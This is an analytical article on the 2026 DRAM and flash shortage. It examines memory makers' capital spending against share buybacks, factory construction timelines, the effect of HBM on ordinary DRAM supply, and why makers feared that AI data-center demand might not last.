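Early forecasts for Samsung and SK Hynix, whose fiscal years follow the calendar, also suggested modest growth. Tom's Hardware's *Memory makers have no plans to increase RAM production* cites a TrendForce forecast that the two companies and Micron would together spend $54 billion in 2026, with DRAM investment across the industry rising by 14%. If the three companies' spending grew at that rate, they spent about $47 billion in 2025. Subtracting all of Micron's December plan from the 2026 forecast leaves $34 billion for Samsung and SK Hynix. Their share would be larger if the forecast covered only DRAM, because Micron's plan included flash.

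Micron alone later spent half of the $54 billion that TrendForce had forecast for the three companies, although Micron's figure includes flash and covers a slightly different twelve months. TrendForce also made its forecast before most of the rise in prices. The three companies' DRAM revenue was about $167 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the investment forecast for the whole year equaled about one month of sales.

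Micron's market outlook for 2027 implies that its rivals are expanding too. According to 鲍's report, Mehrotra told investors in September that he could not see when supply would catch up with demand, even counting the new DRAM cleanrooms planned across the industry. He expected the industry's flash shipments to grow by around 25% in both 2027 and 2028, slightly faster than in 2026. Mehrotra has an interest in persuading customers that memory will stay scarce, but forecasting faster growth in flash shipments doesn't help him do that.

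Sandisk held back more clearly than Micron. The best evidence is from one quarter of 2026, when it spent $4.5 billion on buying back its own shares, about eight times the $562 million it put into capital spending. Higher prices gave Sandisk more cash, but the company chose how to divide it.

Sandisk's reported capex may not include all the investment in its supply, because it makes its flash in factories it shares with Kioxia. But even if the actual investment were twice the reported figure, Sandisk would have spent four times as much on buybacks.

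### What the money bought

Two companies with the same capex can add very different amounts of memory output. Spending on a node transition increases output from an existing factory, often within a year. Spending on HBM tools mostly converts ordinary memory production to HBM, and a new building adds no output until the company has equipped it.

Micron started with quick ways to raise output. In December it said the extra $2 billion in its spending plan would mainly support HBM and its newest DRAM process, 1-gamma. It brought forward equipment orders and sped up installation. Micron expected 1-gamma to provide most of its growth in DRAM bits in 2026 and most of its DRAM output in the second half of the year. In flash, it was relying on a similar move to its G9 process.

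Makers can move to a newer process node without waiting for a new building, but each move adds fewer bits than it used to. Moomoo's *Micron Q3 FY2026 earnings conference call* lists slower bit growth from new processes among the limits on supply. Newer processes also take more steps per wafer, so part of the spending on new tools goes to keeping wafer output from falling.

HBM reduces the supply of ordinary memory more directly. Micron put its trade ratio at 3 to 1, meaning that one bit of HBM takes the place of three bits of DDR5, the standard DRAM in current servers and PCs. It expected the ratio to rise with each new generation of HBM. If h is the share of wafers a maker gives to HBM and r is the trade ratio, its output compared with a factory making only ordinary DRAM is

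total bits = (1 − h) + h/r

Suppose a factory that could make 100 units of ordinary DRAM gives 10% of its wafers to HBM. A new process then gets 20% more bits from every wafer, and the maker raises HBM's share of the wafers to 25%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRAM | 90 | 90 |
| HBM | 3.3 | 10 |
| All DRAM | 93.3 | 100 |

In this invented example, HBM output triples, but a company that buys ordinary DRAM for laptops gains nothing from the new process. Total output rises by 7%, although each wafer now holds 20% more memory. The example shows how a maker can spend heavily, improve its technology and still leave PC and phone companies short of memory.

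Some HBM spending does not increase the amount of memory a maker can produce. Micron is fitting out a plant in Singapore for advanced packaging, which involves stacking finished DRAM chips and connecting them. The plant will let Micron sell more HBM, but the chips in the stacks have to come from its DRAM factories.

In December, Micron expected both its own shipments and the industry's to grow by about 20% in 2026, and by September it had raised its estimate for industry DRAM to around 25%. Tom's Hardware therefore goes too far when it concludes, from the emphasis on HBM and process technology, that the makers' investment would not increase the number of bits available. Counterpoint, however, estimated that DRAM shipments grew by only about 4% in a year. Timing could explain some of the gap, since Micron expected 1-gamma to take over only in the second half of 2026, but the estimates remain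 far apart. Under either estimate, most of the year's growth had to come from existing factories.

By September, Micron's gross margin was higher on conventional DRAM than on HBM, although Tom's Hardware describes HBM as far more lucrative. 鲍 reports that Micron had agreed much higher HBM prices for 2027, which narrowed the gap. Micron had settled the price and volume of its entire 2026 HBM supply by December 2025, before the steepest increases in conventional DRAM prices. If it had cared only about short-term profit, it would have wanted to move wafers back to conventional DRAM. Instead, according to Futurum Research, it aimed to keep its share of the HBM market in line with its share of DRAM as a whole. It had orders to fill, and it presumably didn't want to lose AI chipmakers' business.

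The newer plans put much more money into buildings, which account for most of the planned spending increase in fiscal 2027. Micron's next new US factory won't produce wafers until mid-2027. A year's capex is therefore a poor guide to that year's supply. A company might spend $10 billion on buildings without increasing its output, then raise output sharply two years later on a smaller budget.

Even a new cleanroom doesn't always mean more wafers. Micron is adding cleanroom space at its Hiroshima factory in Japan to fit the additional equipment that newer processes need. The extra memory from this kind of expansion comes mainly from denser chips.

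New factories are also less efficient while production is building up. Futurum Research reports that Micron expected start-up costs to add $100 million to $200 million a quarter during fiscal 2027. Even $200 million is only about 0.3% of the revenue Micron forecast for the first quarter of that year. A much bigger risk is that prices will fall before the factories have earned back their cost.

### Why shareholders might prefer restraint

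Buybacks give shareholders an immediate alternative to that risk. When a company buys and retires its own shares, its profit is divided among fewer of them. Suppose a memory maker earns $10 billion a year and has one billion shares worth $100 each. Spending $10 billion on buybacks would retire a tenth of the shares and raise earnings per share from $10 to $11.11.

If a memory maker spent $10 billion on a factory instead of a buyback, the factory would need to add $1.11 billion to yearly profit to match the buyback. The factory would earn nothing while under construction, and nobody knows what memory will sell for when it opens. The extra supply could also lower the price of everything else the company makes. If the company has $50 billion of yearly sales and the new output reduces prices by 2%, it loses $1 billion a year on its existing business, so the factory has to earn about $2.1 billion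 a year to match the buyback.

This advantage shrinks as the share price rises. At $400 a share, the same $10 billion retires only 2.5% of the shares and raises earnings per share by about 2.6%. To match that, the factory has to add only about $260 million to profit, before allowing for its effect on prices. After a large rise in the share price, shareholders who expect high profits to last have more reason to want factories, though those who expect another glut may prefer the cash.

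Micron's spending plans bothered investors in March even though sales were booming and Muse had been asking three months earlier why the company wasn't spending more. Micron planned to spend more than $25 billion in fiscal 2026, above the $22.4 billion analysts had estimated, and promised a further large increase the next year. Bloomberg Law described the spending as "overshadowing a generally upbeat forecast".

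Investors reacted differently in June, when Micron raised its capex plan again, to about $27 billion, but also forecast quarterly revenue of around $50 billion. Its shares rose 16%, according to The Business Times' *Micron soars after AI-fuelled sales forecast shatters estimates* (2026). The rise suggests that investors would put up with the extra spending if the sales forecast was good enough. It doesn't prove that they liked the spending, because share prices respond to everything in an earnings report at once.

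Micron's share price barely moved in September when the company announced plans to spend $25 billion over the next six months. That much spending would have looked extraordinary in January, but by September it caused little alarm. In the same announcement, Micron forecast revenue well above analysts' estimates and gross margin slightly below them. 财联社 noted that the shares had already risen 273% that year, which had left expectations high.

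Stock-based pay gives managers a reason to care about these reactions. It discourages expansion that shareholders dislike, even if no bonus depends on keeping capex low. Micron recorded $954 million of such pay across the company in the nine months to May 2026. But that year its executives could double capex and still see their shares rise sharply. Micron shares worth $1 million at the start of the year would have been worth about $3.7 million by the end of September. The executives' pay therefore can't have deterred them much once prices surged.

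Micron's funding agreement under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 US law that subsidizes domestic chip factories, limited its share buybacks, so its 2026 accounts don't show how it would have chosen to divide its cash. Micron bought back $300 million of shares in the quarter to November 2025, "as permitted by the terms of the CHIPS agreement", and $650 million in the nine months to May 2026. Its net capex over those nine months was $16.6 billion. Sandisk bought back about seven times as much in a single quarter as Micron did in those nine months, but part of the difference comes from the agreement.

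The limit didn't force Micron to spend its spare cash on factories. Micron repaid $9.4 billion of debt in the same nine months and let the rest build up. In June it said it would eventually return all its excess cash to shareholders, and in September it said larger buybacks would begin on December 9, 2026, the second anniversary of the final CHIPS agreement.

Excess cash means what remains after Micron has paid for capex and built up the reserve it wants to keep. The promise therefore doesn't cap spending on factories, but it makes the choice between factories and buybacks more visible, because once the reserve is full, each extra dollar spent on a cleanroom leaves one less for shareholders. 박 (2026) reported in *마이크론 "초과 현금은 자사주 매입"…12월부터 주주환원 확대* that Micron expected to reach its reserve target by the end of November. It had authority to buy only another $2.2 billion of shares, less than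 a week of free cash flow at the rate of the quarter just ended, and Murphy said the company would soon seek approval for more.

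## How quickly could new supply have arrived?

A company that decided in January 2026 to build a new memory factory would probably have made its first wafers there in the second half of 2028, even on land it already owned. Buying an existing chip factory could have saved about a year. PC and phone makers were short of memory in 2026, and any extra supply that year had to come from factories already running.

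### The steps in building a factory

The durations below are rough figures for a large memory factory. Companies overlap the steps where they can, for example by ordering tools during construction, so the whole project takes less time than the durations added together.

| Step | Rough duration |
|---|---|
| Permits and site preparation | Months at an existing site, up to several years at a new one |
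| Building shell and cleanroom | 18 to 24 months |
| Delivery of tools | 6 to 18 months from the order |
| Installation of the first tools | 3 to 6 months |
| First wafers, testing and customer qualification | 6 to 9 months |
| Yield improvement and expansion to full output | A year or more |

Construction takes so long partly because a cleanroom needs filtered air, floors that hardly vibrate, and pipes for ultrapure water and dozens of gases. The tools come from a handful of suppliers, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. By June 2026 Micron had signed a multi-year supply agreement for them and was working with suppliers to speed up the delivery and installation of its tools, according to moomoo.

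Once the tools work, a DRAM wafer still takes around three months to go through hundreds of processing steps. Large customers then test the chips in their own machines before ordering in volume. Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is usually low at first, and improving it matters as much as adding machines. A factory that raises its yield from 50% to 90% gets 80% more working chips from the same number of wafers.

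Factories were taking longer to build in 2026. In December 2025, Micron reported that cleanroom construction times were lengthening across the regions where it operates. On its June 2026 earnings call, it cited long construction times, a shortage of skilled tradespeople, complicated permits and the need for more energy infrastructure as obstacles. Data centers need many of the same electricians and power connections, so the AI boom may well have slowed factory construction.

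### Micron's construction dates

Micron's New York factory was the slowest of its projects. The company announced it in 2022 and by September 2025 had completed only the first phases of the environmental study. It broke ground in early 2026 and poured the first concrete in July, about four years after the announcement (박, 2026, *4년 기다린 마이크론 뉴욕 메가팹…2029년부터 D램 생산*).

In December 2025 Micron expected supply from New York in 2030 and beyond, but 박's article puts the first DRAM production in 2029. Micron may have brought the date forward, since Chen (2026) reported in *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout* that the project was ahead of schedule. Part of the difference could also be the time between making the first chips and shipping them in useful quantities.

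Building was faster at sites where Micron already operated. Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026) announced a new flash factory at its existing site in Singapore, with the first wafers due in the second half of 2028, roughly two and a half years after the decision. MarketBeat reports that Manish Bhatia, who runs Micron's operations, expected no extra flash capacity from the new cleanroom before then.

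The quickest way to add factory space was to buy an existing factory. In March 2026 Micron completed its purchase of one in Tongluo, Taiwan, from Powerchip, one of the Taiwanese makers that had stopped competing in DRAM after 2008. Micron did not mention Tongluo in its December remarks, so the purchase roughly shows how soon a maker could have added supply if it had decided in early 2026 to expand as fast as possible. Although the building already existed, Micron did not expect meaningful shipments until its 2028 fiscal year, which starts in September 2027.

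| Micron project | Stage in March 2026 | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, first factory | Under construction | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Tongluo, Taiwan | Existing building, just bought | Meaningful shipments from September 2027 or later |
| Singapore (flash) | Breaking ground | First wafers in the second half of 2028 |
| Idaho, second factory | Preparing the ground | Operational by the end of 2028 |
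| New York, first factory | Preparing the ground | 2029 or 2030 |

A new factory's first wafers add very little to supply. Mehrotra told investors in September that output becomes meaningful only a few quarters after it starts (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). Wafers that start coming out of Idaho in mid-2027 would therefore make a noticeable difference around early 2028.

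Extra money did not speed up Micron's Idaho factory much. In September 2025 Micron expected the first wafers in the second half of 2027, and by December it had moved the date up to mid-2027. Between December and March it raised its capital spending plan for the fiscal year by another $5 billion or more, but the date stayed the same. Prices were at record highs and Micron was turning away customers, so it had strong reason to open the factory sooner if it could.

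### Samsung, SK Hynix and the flash makers

At the end of 2025, Samsung and SK Hynix were the only large DRAM makers that could expand their production lines, and only modestly, according to TrendForce's *Micron Reveals Three Culprits Behind Memory Crunch*. A maker with spare cleanroom space can skip construction and order tools right away. But the tools take six months or more to arrive and a few months to install, and the first wafers take another three months to process, so an order placed in January 2026 would still have produced hardly any memory by the end of the year.

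Larger additions at these two companies also needed new buildings. By August 2026 SK Hynix had approved $38.3 billion for new factories in South Korea, according to The Motley Fool's *Why This Memory Chip Boom May Have More Staying Power*. At the usual pace, a factory started with that money would open in 2028 or later.

CXMT, the Chinese DRAM maker, had the most aggressive plan. The Motley Fool cites a Reuters report that CXMT intended to expand from about 300,000 wafers a month to more than 600,000. TrendForce relays an estimate that 900,000 wafers a month would be 40% of world DRAM capacity, which implies a total of about 2.25 million. CXMT's expansion would therefore add about 13% to the world's wafer capacity, but less to its bit capacity if CXMT's older processes store fewer bits per wafer. A maker willing to build could thus plan a large increase, but CXMT faces the same construction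 and equipment delays as other makers, along with US export controls on chipmaking tools.

Flash makers had little unused space either. TrendForce's *SanDisk Beats Forecasts with 600%+ Profit Jump* (2026) cites a Barron's report that Sandisk and rivals such as Micron would not have new capacity until 2027 or 2028. The factories Sandisk shares with Kioxia in Yokkaichi and Kitakami, Japan, were running at full capacity. The partners were expanding K2, a newer building at Kitakami, where they could add capacity before any factory begun in 2026 could open.

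### Getting more from existing factories

Memory supply grew at a fairly ordinary rate in 2026. Micron estimated that DRAM demand grew by a percentage in the low 20s in 2025, and it forecast similar growth for 2026.

| Forecast | Made in | DRAM | NAND flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, by Micron | December 2025 | About 20% | About 20% |
| 2026, by Micron | March 2026 | Low 20s | About 20% |
| 2026, by Micron | September 2026 | Around 25% | |
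| 2027, by TrendForce | August 2026 | About 24% | |
| 2027 and 2028, by Micron | September 2026 | | Around 25% a year |

Growth of 20% was far too little to meet demand. In December 2025 Micron could supply only about 55% to 60% of what its main customers wanted, according to TrendForce's report on its earnings call. It would have needed 67% to 82% more output to fill those orders. At 25% growth a year, that would take more than two years even if demand stayed flat. Some of the orders were probably inflated, as they were during the pandemic, but no maker could have closed a gap of that size within a year.

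Makers could not sell much from stock. Micron's inventory equaled 126 days of output in November 2025 and 120 days in May 2026, and much of that would have been wafers still in production. Running it down by another ten days would have given a one-time increase of less than 3% in a year's shipments.

#### Newer processes

Most of Micron's growth came from node transitions, but its gains were limited by how many lines it could convert and how much each conversion added. If a new process gets 30% more bits from each wafer, and a maker raises the share of its wafers on that process from 20% to 70% in a year, its bit output rises by 14%. If the extra processing steps also reduce the number of wafers it can handle by 5%, the increase is only 8%.

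Micron was already converting quickly, and by March it expected 1-gamma and G9 to account for most of its output by the middle of 2026. Its next DRAM and flash processes were still in development, and EconoTimes' *Micron Sets 2027 DRAM and NAND Ramp Targets* (2026) reports that Micron planned to start volume production on them in the second half of 2027. Deciding in January to spend more might have converted some of the remaining lines sooner, if the tools were available, but it could not have made the next processes ready for production.

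Samsung had more old lines to upgrade. According to TrendForce, it reportedly planned to convert 30% to 40% of its capacity on an older process, 1a, to the next one, 1b, and use the converted lines for ordinary memory. A line produces less while engineers replace its equipment, so even this kind of conversion reduces supply before increasing it.

#### Moving wafers between HBM and ordinary DRAM

HBM takes more silicon per bit than ordinary DRAM because its chips need room for the connections that run through the stack, and one bad chip can ruin the whole stack. S&P Global (2026) reports that by June Micron put this trade ratio at more than 3 to 1.

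At a trade ratio of 3 to 1, a factory that could make 100 units of ordinary DRAM and gives 10% of its wafers to HBM makes 90 units of ordinary DRAM and 3.3 of HBM, so its total output falls by nearly 7%. If it gives 30% of its wafers to HBM, it makes 70 units of ordinary DRAM and 10 of HBM, so HBM is 12.5% of the bits. That is close to TrendForce's forecast for 2027, which The Motley Fool reports as HBM using about 30% of the three largest makers' DRAM capacity and providing 13% of their bits.

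HBM's growing share of wafers also means that forecasts of total DRAM growth overstate the growth in ordinary memory. Suppose HBM took 20% of wafers in 2026 and takes 30% in 2027, with the trade ratio still at 3 to 1. If total DRAM output grows by 24%, as TrendForce expects, HBM output doubles but ordinary DRAM output grows by only about 18%.

Makers could also move wafers from HBM back to ordinary DRAM, which was probably the fastest way to help PC and phone companies. If the factory with 30% of its wafers in HBM moved a third of those wafers back, it would make 80 units of ordinary DRAM instead of 70, an increase of 14%. This would require no new building, and the extra memory could reach customers within perhaps half a year. According to TrendForce, Samsung did some of this as it switched to a new generation of HBM.

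Ordinary server DRAM had been more profitable than HBM from the first quarter of 2026, according to The Motley Fool, but Micron had already promised its HBM for the year to customers. A large shift from HBM to ordinary DRAM would have left AI chipmakers with processors they couldn't finish. Total memory output would have risen, but much of the shortage would have moved from laptops to AI servers, whose buyers were willing to pay more.

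#### Converting flash factories to DRAM

Some companies converted cleanroom space from flash to DRAM, whereas Samsung had converted space from DRAM to flash before the 2007 glut. A conversion doesn't require a new building, but the maker still needs different tools and has to qualify the new line. These conversions helped DRAM buyers but left less flash for companies that needed SSDs. In March Micron listed them among the reasons that flash supply was growing slowly.

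### How much of the bottleneck dates from 2023?

Micron lacked spare cleanroom space in 2026 partly because of the last slump. The company cut its capex by $5 billion in fiscal 2023, and a building started that year could have been producing wafers by 2026. Before demand jumped, Micron had also given up some wafer capacity by moving idle machines to newer processes.

Its rivals' experience makes the slump look less important for the industry as a whole. SK Hynix planned to cut its 2023 investment by more than half, and Samsung's chip division slightly increased its own, yet both companies had only a little room to expand at the end of 2025. If the cuts had been the main cause of the shortage, Samsung should have had much more capacity to spare than SK Hynix. (Samsung's investment covers other kinds of chips as well, so the comparison is not a clean one.)

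Micron's New York project is also weak evidence that the slump delayed new supply. Weak finances may have made Micron less eager to hurry, but it couldn't start construction until it had finished the environmental review, and it didn't sign its final CHIPS Act agreement until December 2024.

A larger cause was that makers had expected much less demand. Before December 2025, Micron expected the HBM market to reach $100 billion a year in 2030. It moved that date up to 2028 in December and to 2027 by June 2026, according to Futurum Research. Forecasts for flash also jumped. In January 2026, Sandisk's chief executive, David Goeckeler, said forecasts of that year's growth in data-center demand had risen from the mid-20s to the high 60s in percentage terms, TrendForce reported.

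A flash maker that had prepared for data-center demand to grow 25% could have met only three quarters of total demand if it grew 67% instead. No maker can correct an error that large in time when the forecast changes within months and a factory takes two and a half years to build. If makers had kept spending through 2023, they would have entered the shortage with more cleanrooms and prices would probably have risen less, but they would still have been building for a much smaller market.

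### What was still a choice in January

In 2026, the makers could mainly choose which customers got the memory. They could move wafers between products, convert old lines a little faster, and fill the small amount of free cleanroom space at Samsung and SK Hynix. These steps could not have made up for the factories they hadn't started in 2023 or 2024, so no decision in January 2026 could have prevented most of that year's shortage.

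Memory makers had somewhat more control over supply in 2027. Tools ordered in early 2026 could produce memory all year, and a company could buy an existing factory, as Micron did. But the first Idaho factory was already being built almost as fast as possible, and new buildings begun in 2026 would open too late. TrendForce's forecast of 24% DRAM growth in 2027 is similar to Micron's estimate for 2026, even though prices had multiplied in between.

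Memory makers had much more room to increase supply for 2028 and later. Micron planned to start building a second cleanroom at Tongluo, about the same size as the first, by early September 2026. If it could have started in March, as soon as it owned the site, the memory might have arrived up to six months earlier. Micron and its rivals could also have started more buildings, as far as permits and available workers allowed.

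By October 2026 the makers expected the shortage to outlast these projects. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*, reported that both companies were spending more but blamed the continuing shortage on AI demand and increasingly complex manufacturing. Swain reported that Mehrotra expected conditions in 2027 and 2028 to be "much tighter" than in 2026. Scott DeBoer, Micron's technology chief, thought supply and demand might stay out of balance for another two years, according to EconoTimes.

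The construction dates make Micron's claim about supply believable. Its claim about demand is less certain, and Micron had a reason to make demand sound strong, since it had already sold more than three quarters of its 2027 output and was mostly negotiating sales for 2028. TrendForce expected flash supply to loosen in the second half of 2027, before the new Singapore factory was due to open. If TrendForce is right, a flash maker that rushed to build in January 2026 would open its factory in a weakening market. Its managers would have had to decide to build more than two years before knowing what AI companies would still be buying.

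## Why did makers fear that AI demand would not last?

A memory factory begun in early 2026 would start selling its output in 2028, mostly to a handful of companies for their AI data centers. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts the cost of a new factory at $15 billion to $20 billion. To earn that back, the owner would need those customers to keep buying for years after the factory opened.

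### Dependence on a few customers

Servers accounted for 60% to 70% of memory demand by May 2026, up from around 30% before the AI boom, according to Jefferies figures in Fortune (2026). A cut in data-center spending would therefore lower memory prices about twice as much as before. If servers take 65% of all memory and their demand falls by a fifth, total demand falls by 13%. With the elasticity of −0.25 from the earlier glut example, the price would fall by about 43%. When servers took 30%, the same cut would have lowered total demand by 6% and the price by about 22%.

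Prices could also fall without any cut in spending. Most data-center memory goes into new servers, so a cloud company with a flat budget has little reason to buy more each year, but makers were raising output by 20% to 25% a year. If customers spent the same total on memory as the year before and makers shipped 25% more, the average price would fall by 20%. A maker that added capacity for 2028 was counting on its customers to keep raising their budgets.

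### How the customers were paying

By October 2026, the largest cloud companies had much less cash left over after paying for data centers. Their capital spending had risen from less than half of their operating cash flow to more than 80%, and to 96% at Microsoft, according to a Counterpoint researcher's talk reported by 황 (2026) in *2028년 메모리 공급 늘지만 빅테크 구매 여력 줄어*.

The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). All but Microsoft spent more cash in the latest quarter than they took in. Google's $9.1 billion shortfall slightly overstates the strain, because it was partly due to a European Commission fine and to inventory for sales of its own AI chips.

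Some of the spending also depended on outside investors. Meta will pay 20% of the $41 billion cost of data centers in Louisiana and Texas and then rent them, leaving other investors to provide about $33 billion. The big technology companies, including Oracle, had committed more than $3 trillion to data centers, leases and energy, according to Bloomberg figures in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Those commitments make a sudden halt in spending less likely, but they also use up cash that the companies might otherwise spend on memory in 2028.

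A company that builds from its own profits can continue as long as its business does well, but one that borrows also needs patient lenders and shareholders. Chang (2026) reported in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* that investors were watching closely for returns. Memory orders could therefore drop if credit became harder to get, even while people used AI as much as ever.

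### OpenAI's 900,000 wafers a month

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had the largest plans of any customer and some of the least certain finances. In October 2025 it signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix for Stargate, its data-center program. OpenAI (2025) announced that the two makers were "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". SK Group (2025), which controls SK Hynix, called its agreement a letter of intent and gave 900,000 as an upper limit on demand. According to Tom's Hardware, 900,000 wafers a month would be around 40% of the world's DRAM output. SK Hynix was then making only about 160,000 wafers of HBM a month, according to TrendForce.

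If a $20 billion factory made 100,000 wafers a month, the makers would need nine of them, costing $180 billion, to supply 900,000. OpenAI had not promised to buy anything. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM* explains that the letters created no enforceable obligation to buy or deliver chips, and Jie (2026), in *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*, calls the 900,000 figure a production target.

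In March 2026 OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand their Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts. They had failed to agree on financing, and OpenAI had changed its capacity requirements several times. The Deep Dive took this as a sign that the demand behind the Seoul agreements was falling apart, and argued that the agreements had helped cause the shortage. Contract prices surged after October 2025, but cloud companies were also raising their orders then, so the timing alone doesn't show how much OpenAI contributed.

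OpenAI's retreat from Abilene barely affected the memory makers. By the end of October, according to Jie, Samsung had sold all of its HBM for 2027, and SK Hynix considered its production through 2029 effectively accounted for, although that included volumes it was still negotiating. Other customers were ready to buy whatever OpenAI didn't. They might not be ready to in a slump, because a loss of confidence in AI would probably hurt OpenAI, its partners and the cloud companies at the same time.

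### Inflated orders and thriftier software

Buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to order more than they need. A company that needs 100 units and expects its suppliers to fill half of each order will ask for 200. Once supply improves, it cancels the extra orders and may use up its stockpile before buying again, so orders can fall much further than actual use. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* mentions reports of hoarding by street traders and major manufacturers, from Shenzhen to California.

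The shortage looked much larger in makers' orders than in estimates for the whole market. TrendForce forecast, according to PC Gamer, that memory supply would grow by 23% in 2026 and demand by 35%. If supply and demand had been equal in 2025, demand would have exceeded supply by about 10% in 2026. Yet in December 2025, Micron's main customers wanted 67% to 82% more than it could provide, and in autumn 2026 SK Hynix's head of HBM sales, Kim Ki-tae, said customers were requesting more than twice what it could supply.

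Part of the difference is probably real, since AI companies' needs were growing faster than phone makers'. But padded orders, like those placed during the pandemic, would produce the same pattern.

Software threatened demand more slowly. While a language model writes an answer, it keeps intermediate results for all the text so far in a key-value cache, which grows with the length of the conversation and the number of users. *Rating AI supply chain bottlenecks*, a Transcript Desk interview about shortages of AI parts, covers TurboQuant, a method that compresses this cache, and other ways around memory limits. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks the cache by three quarters. If the cache took up half of a server's memory, the server could then do the same work with about 38% less memory.

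AI companies might well use the savings to handle longer conversations or more users, and so buy as much memory as before. Micron expected larger models, longer texts and more simultaneous users to keep raising memory needs. In September, however, 鲍 reported that Micron had slightly lowered its forecast for how fast the memory in each server would grow, because supply was tight. High prices were also leading companies to redesign products. The Next Web reported, for example, that Samsung was preparing a cheap SSD without its own DRAM. Some of these reductions in memory use will probably outlast the shortage, because companies will have no need to reverse them.

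### What the makers said

Samsung was openly worried about oversupply before the January reporting. In November 2025 it told investors at a Morgan Stanley event that it would prioritize long-term profitability over rapid expansion, according to a Korean newspaper report relayed by TrendForce (2025). Shareholders like to hear that a company won't oversupply its own market, so the statement is fairly weak evidence of what Samsung's managers privately expected.

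In March 2026, Zuhair's *Memory Suppliers Are Actually Worried the Demand Boom Won’t Last ‘Too Long’* cited a report in the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Samsung expected the shortage to end by 2028 and was matching its investment to demand forecasts to avoid overinvesting. GMT8 Press' *AI drives performance to record levels, but Samsung worries*, from the same month, explained the 2028 date. Production lines take about two years to build, so new capacity at Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would arrive at around the same time. According to the article, the risk of oversupply was greater in flash, which has more competitors.

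Although the headline of Zuhair's article described suppliers as "already rethinking expansion plans", Zuhair expected no changes for now because customers still wanted more than the makers could produce. The makers' spending that spring also suggests that they weren't cutting back. Global Semi Research's *Memory Chipmakers Aren't Spending Too Much—They're Spending Too Little* (2026) reports that Micron raised its capex plan by $5 billion in March and that SK Hynix committed more than $8 billion to EUV machines.

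The Korean companies didn't agree about how long the boom would last, either. SK Hynix had warned that the shortage could continue until 2030, eeNews Europe reported. A factory that opened in 2028 would have two good years if SK Hynix was right, but it might open into a falling market if Samsung was. In June, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, announced a $576 billion investment drive led by both companies, according to The Next Web. Totals like this usually cover many years and include money that companies may never spend, but by then neither maker was presenting itself as hesitant.

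### What a year's wait is worth

A company can be fairly optimistic about demand and still be better off waiting. Suppose a factory costs $20 billion whether the company builds it this year or next. A factory built now is worth $40 billion if AI demand lasts and $5 billion if it slumps. If the company waits a year, it builds only if demand has held up, but the factory is then worth $32 billion because it misses a year of good prices.

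| | Demand lasts | Demand slumps | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | Gain $20 billion | Lose $15 billion | Gain $2.5 billion |
| Wait a year | Gain $12 billion | $0 | Gain $6 billion |

If p is the probability that demand lasts, the average gains in billions of dollars are

build now = 40p + 5(1 − p) − 20 = 35p − 15

wait = 12p

Building now is better than waiting when 35p − 15 is greater than 12p, or when p is above 15/23 (about 65%). It makes money on average when p is above about 43%. A manager who puts p between those two figures would therefore expect the factory to make money but still prefer to delay it. The gap reflects what economists call the option value of waiting, which exists because the company can't get most of its money back once it has built.

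Makers can sometimes avoid choosing between waiting and committing the whole sum by building in stages. Because construction comes first, a company can start on the shell and cleanroom and order most of the tools later. Suppose the shell costs $6 billion of the $20 billion. If demand slumps and the company abandons the project, it loses $6 billion. Otherwise it gains the full $20 billion. At even odds that averages a gain of $7 billion, which is better than either alternative. Micron's plan for fiscal 2027 resembles this approach because construction accounts for most of the increase in spending, although a company confident in demand would also have to begin with buildings.

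The example makes waiting look better than it often is, because it assumes that one year is enough to show whether a slump is coming. If half of all slumps gave no sign within that year, the company would sometimes wait, see strong demand, build, and still face a slump. Its average gain from waiting would drop from $6 billion to $2.25 billion, slightly less than from building at once. The makers were in a similar position, since strong demand in 2026 was only limited evidence of demand in 2028.

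Waiting also costs more when rivals build first. If their factories win over customers, the late factory might be worth $24 billion, and the company should build now at any probability above 48%. But rivals' new output also lowers the value of the early factory. If the early factory's value falls from $40 billion to $34 billion, the threshold goes back up to 60%. A company that waits is therefore at greater risk from losing customers it would have kept than from the extra supply itself.

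Axios' *Why the memory chip boom is a problem* (2026) cited reports that by July Apple was talking to Chinese memory makers about buying cheaper chips. Apple had blamed memory costs for its own price increases. The Pentagon had blacklisted some of the Chinese companies. Because testing a new supplier's chips takes effort, a phone company that has done it may well keep buying them after the shortage ends.

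### Spending in 2026 beat the forecasts

In January, analysts expected Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta to spend $523 billion on capital spending in 2026, but the four had already spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. Fitzgerald's tally of the companies' own plans shows that the January forecast quickly went out of date.

| Plans as of | Amazon | Google | Meta | Microsoft | All four |
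|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $200 billion | $175–185 billion | $115–135 billion | Over $140 billion (estimate) | Over $640 billion |
| July 2026 | $220 billion | $195–205 billion | $130–145 billion | $175 billion | $720–745 billion |
| October 2026 | $220 billion | $195–205 billion | $135–145 billion | $170 billion | $720–740 billion |

EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same October range, which is 38% to 41% above the January forecast. Around the turn of the year, TrendForce had expected the eight largest cloud companies together to spend just over $600 billion. Microsoft trimmed its plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered data-center capacity late.

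Part of the increase in spending went to higher memory prices rather than more memory. Borecraft's *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends* reports that Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its capex to higher component prices, and that Meta gave the same reason for raising its capex range. If memory took 47% of the four companies' budgets, as TrendForce estimated for the big cloud companies, about $340 billion of the total went to memory makers and under $400 billion to everything else. The higher-than-expected spending is good evidence that customers were willing to pay, but weaker evidence that they were building far more than analysts had expected.

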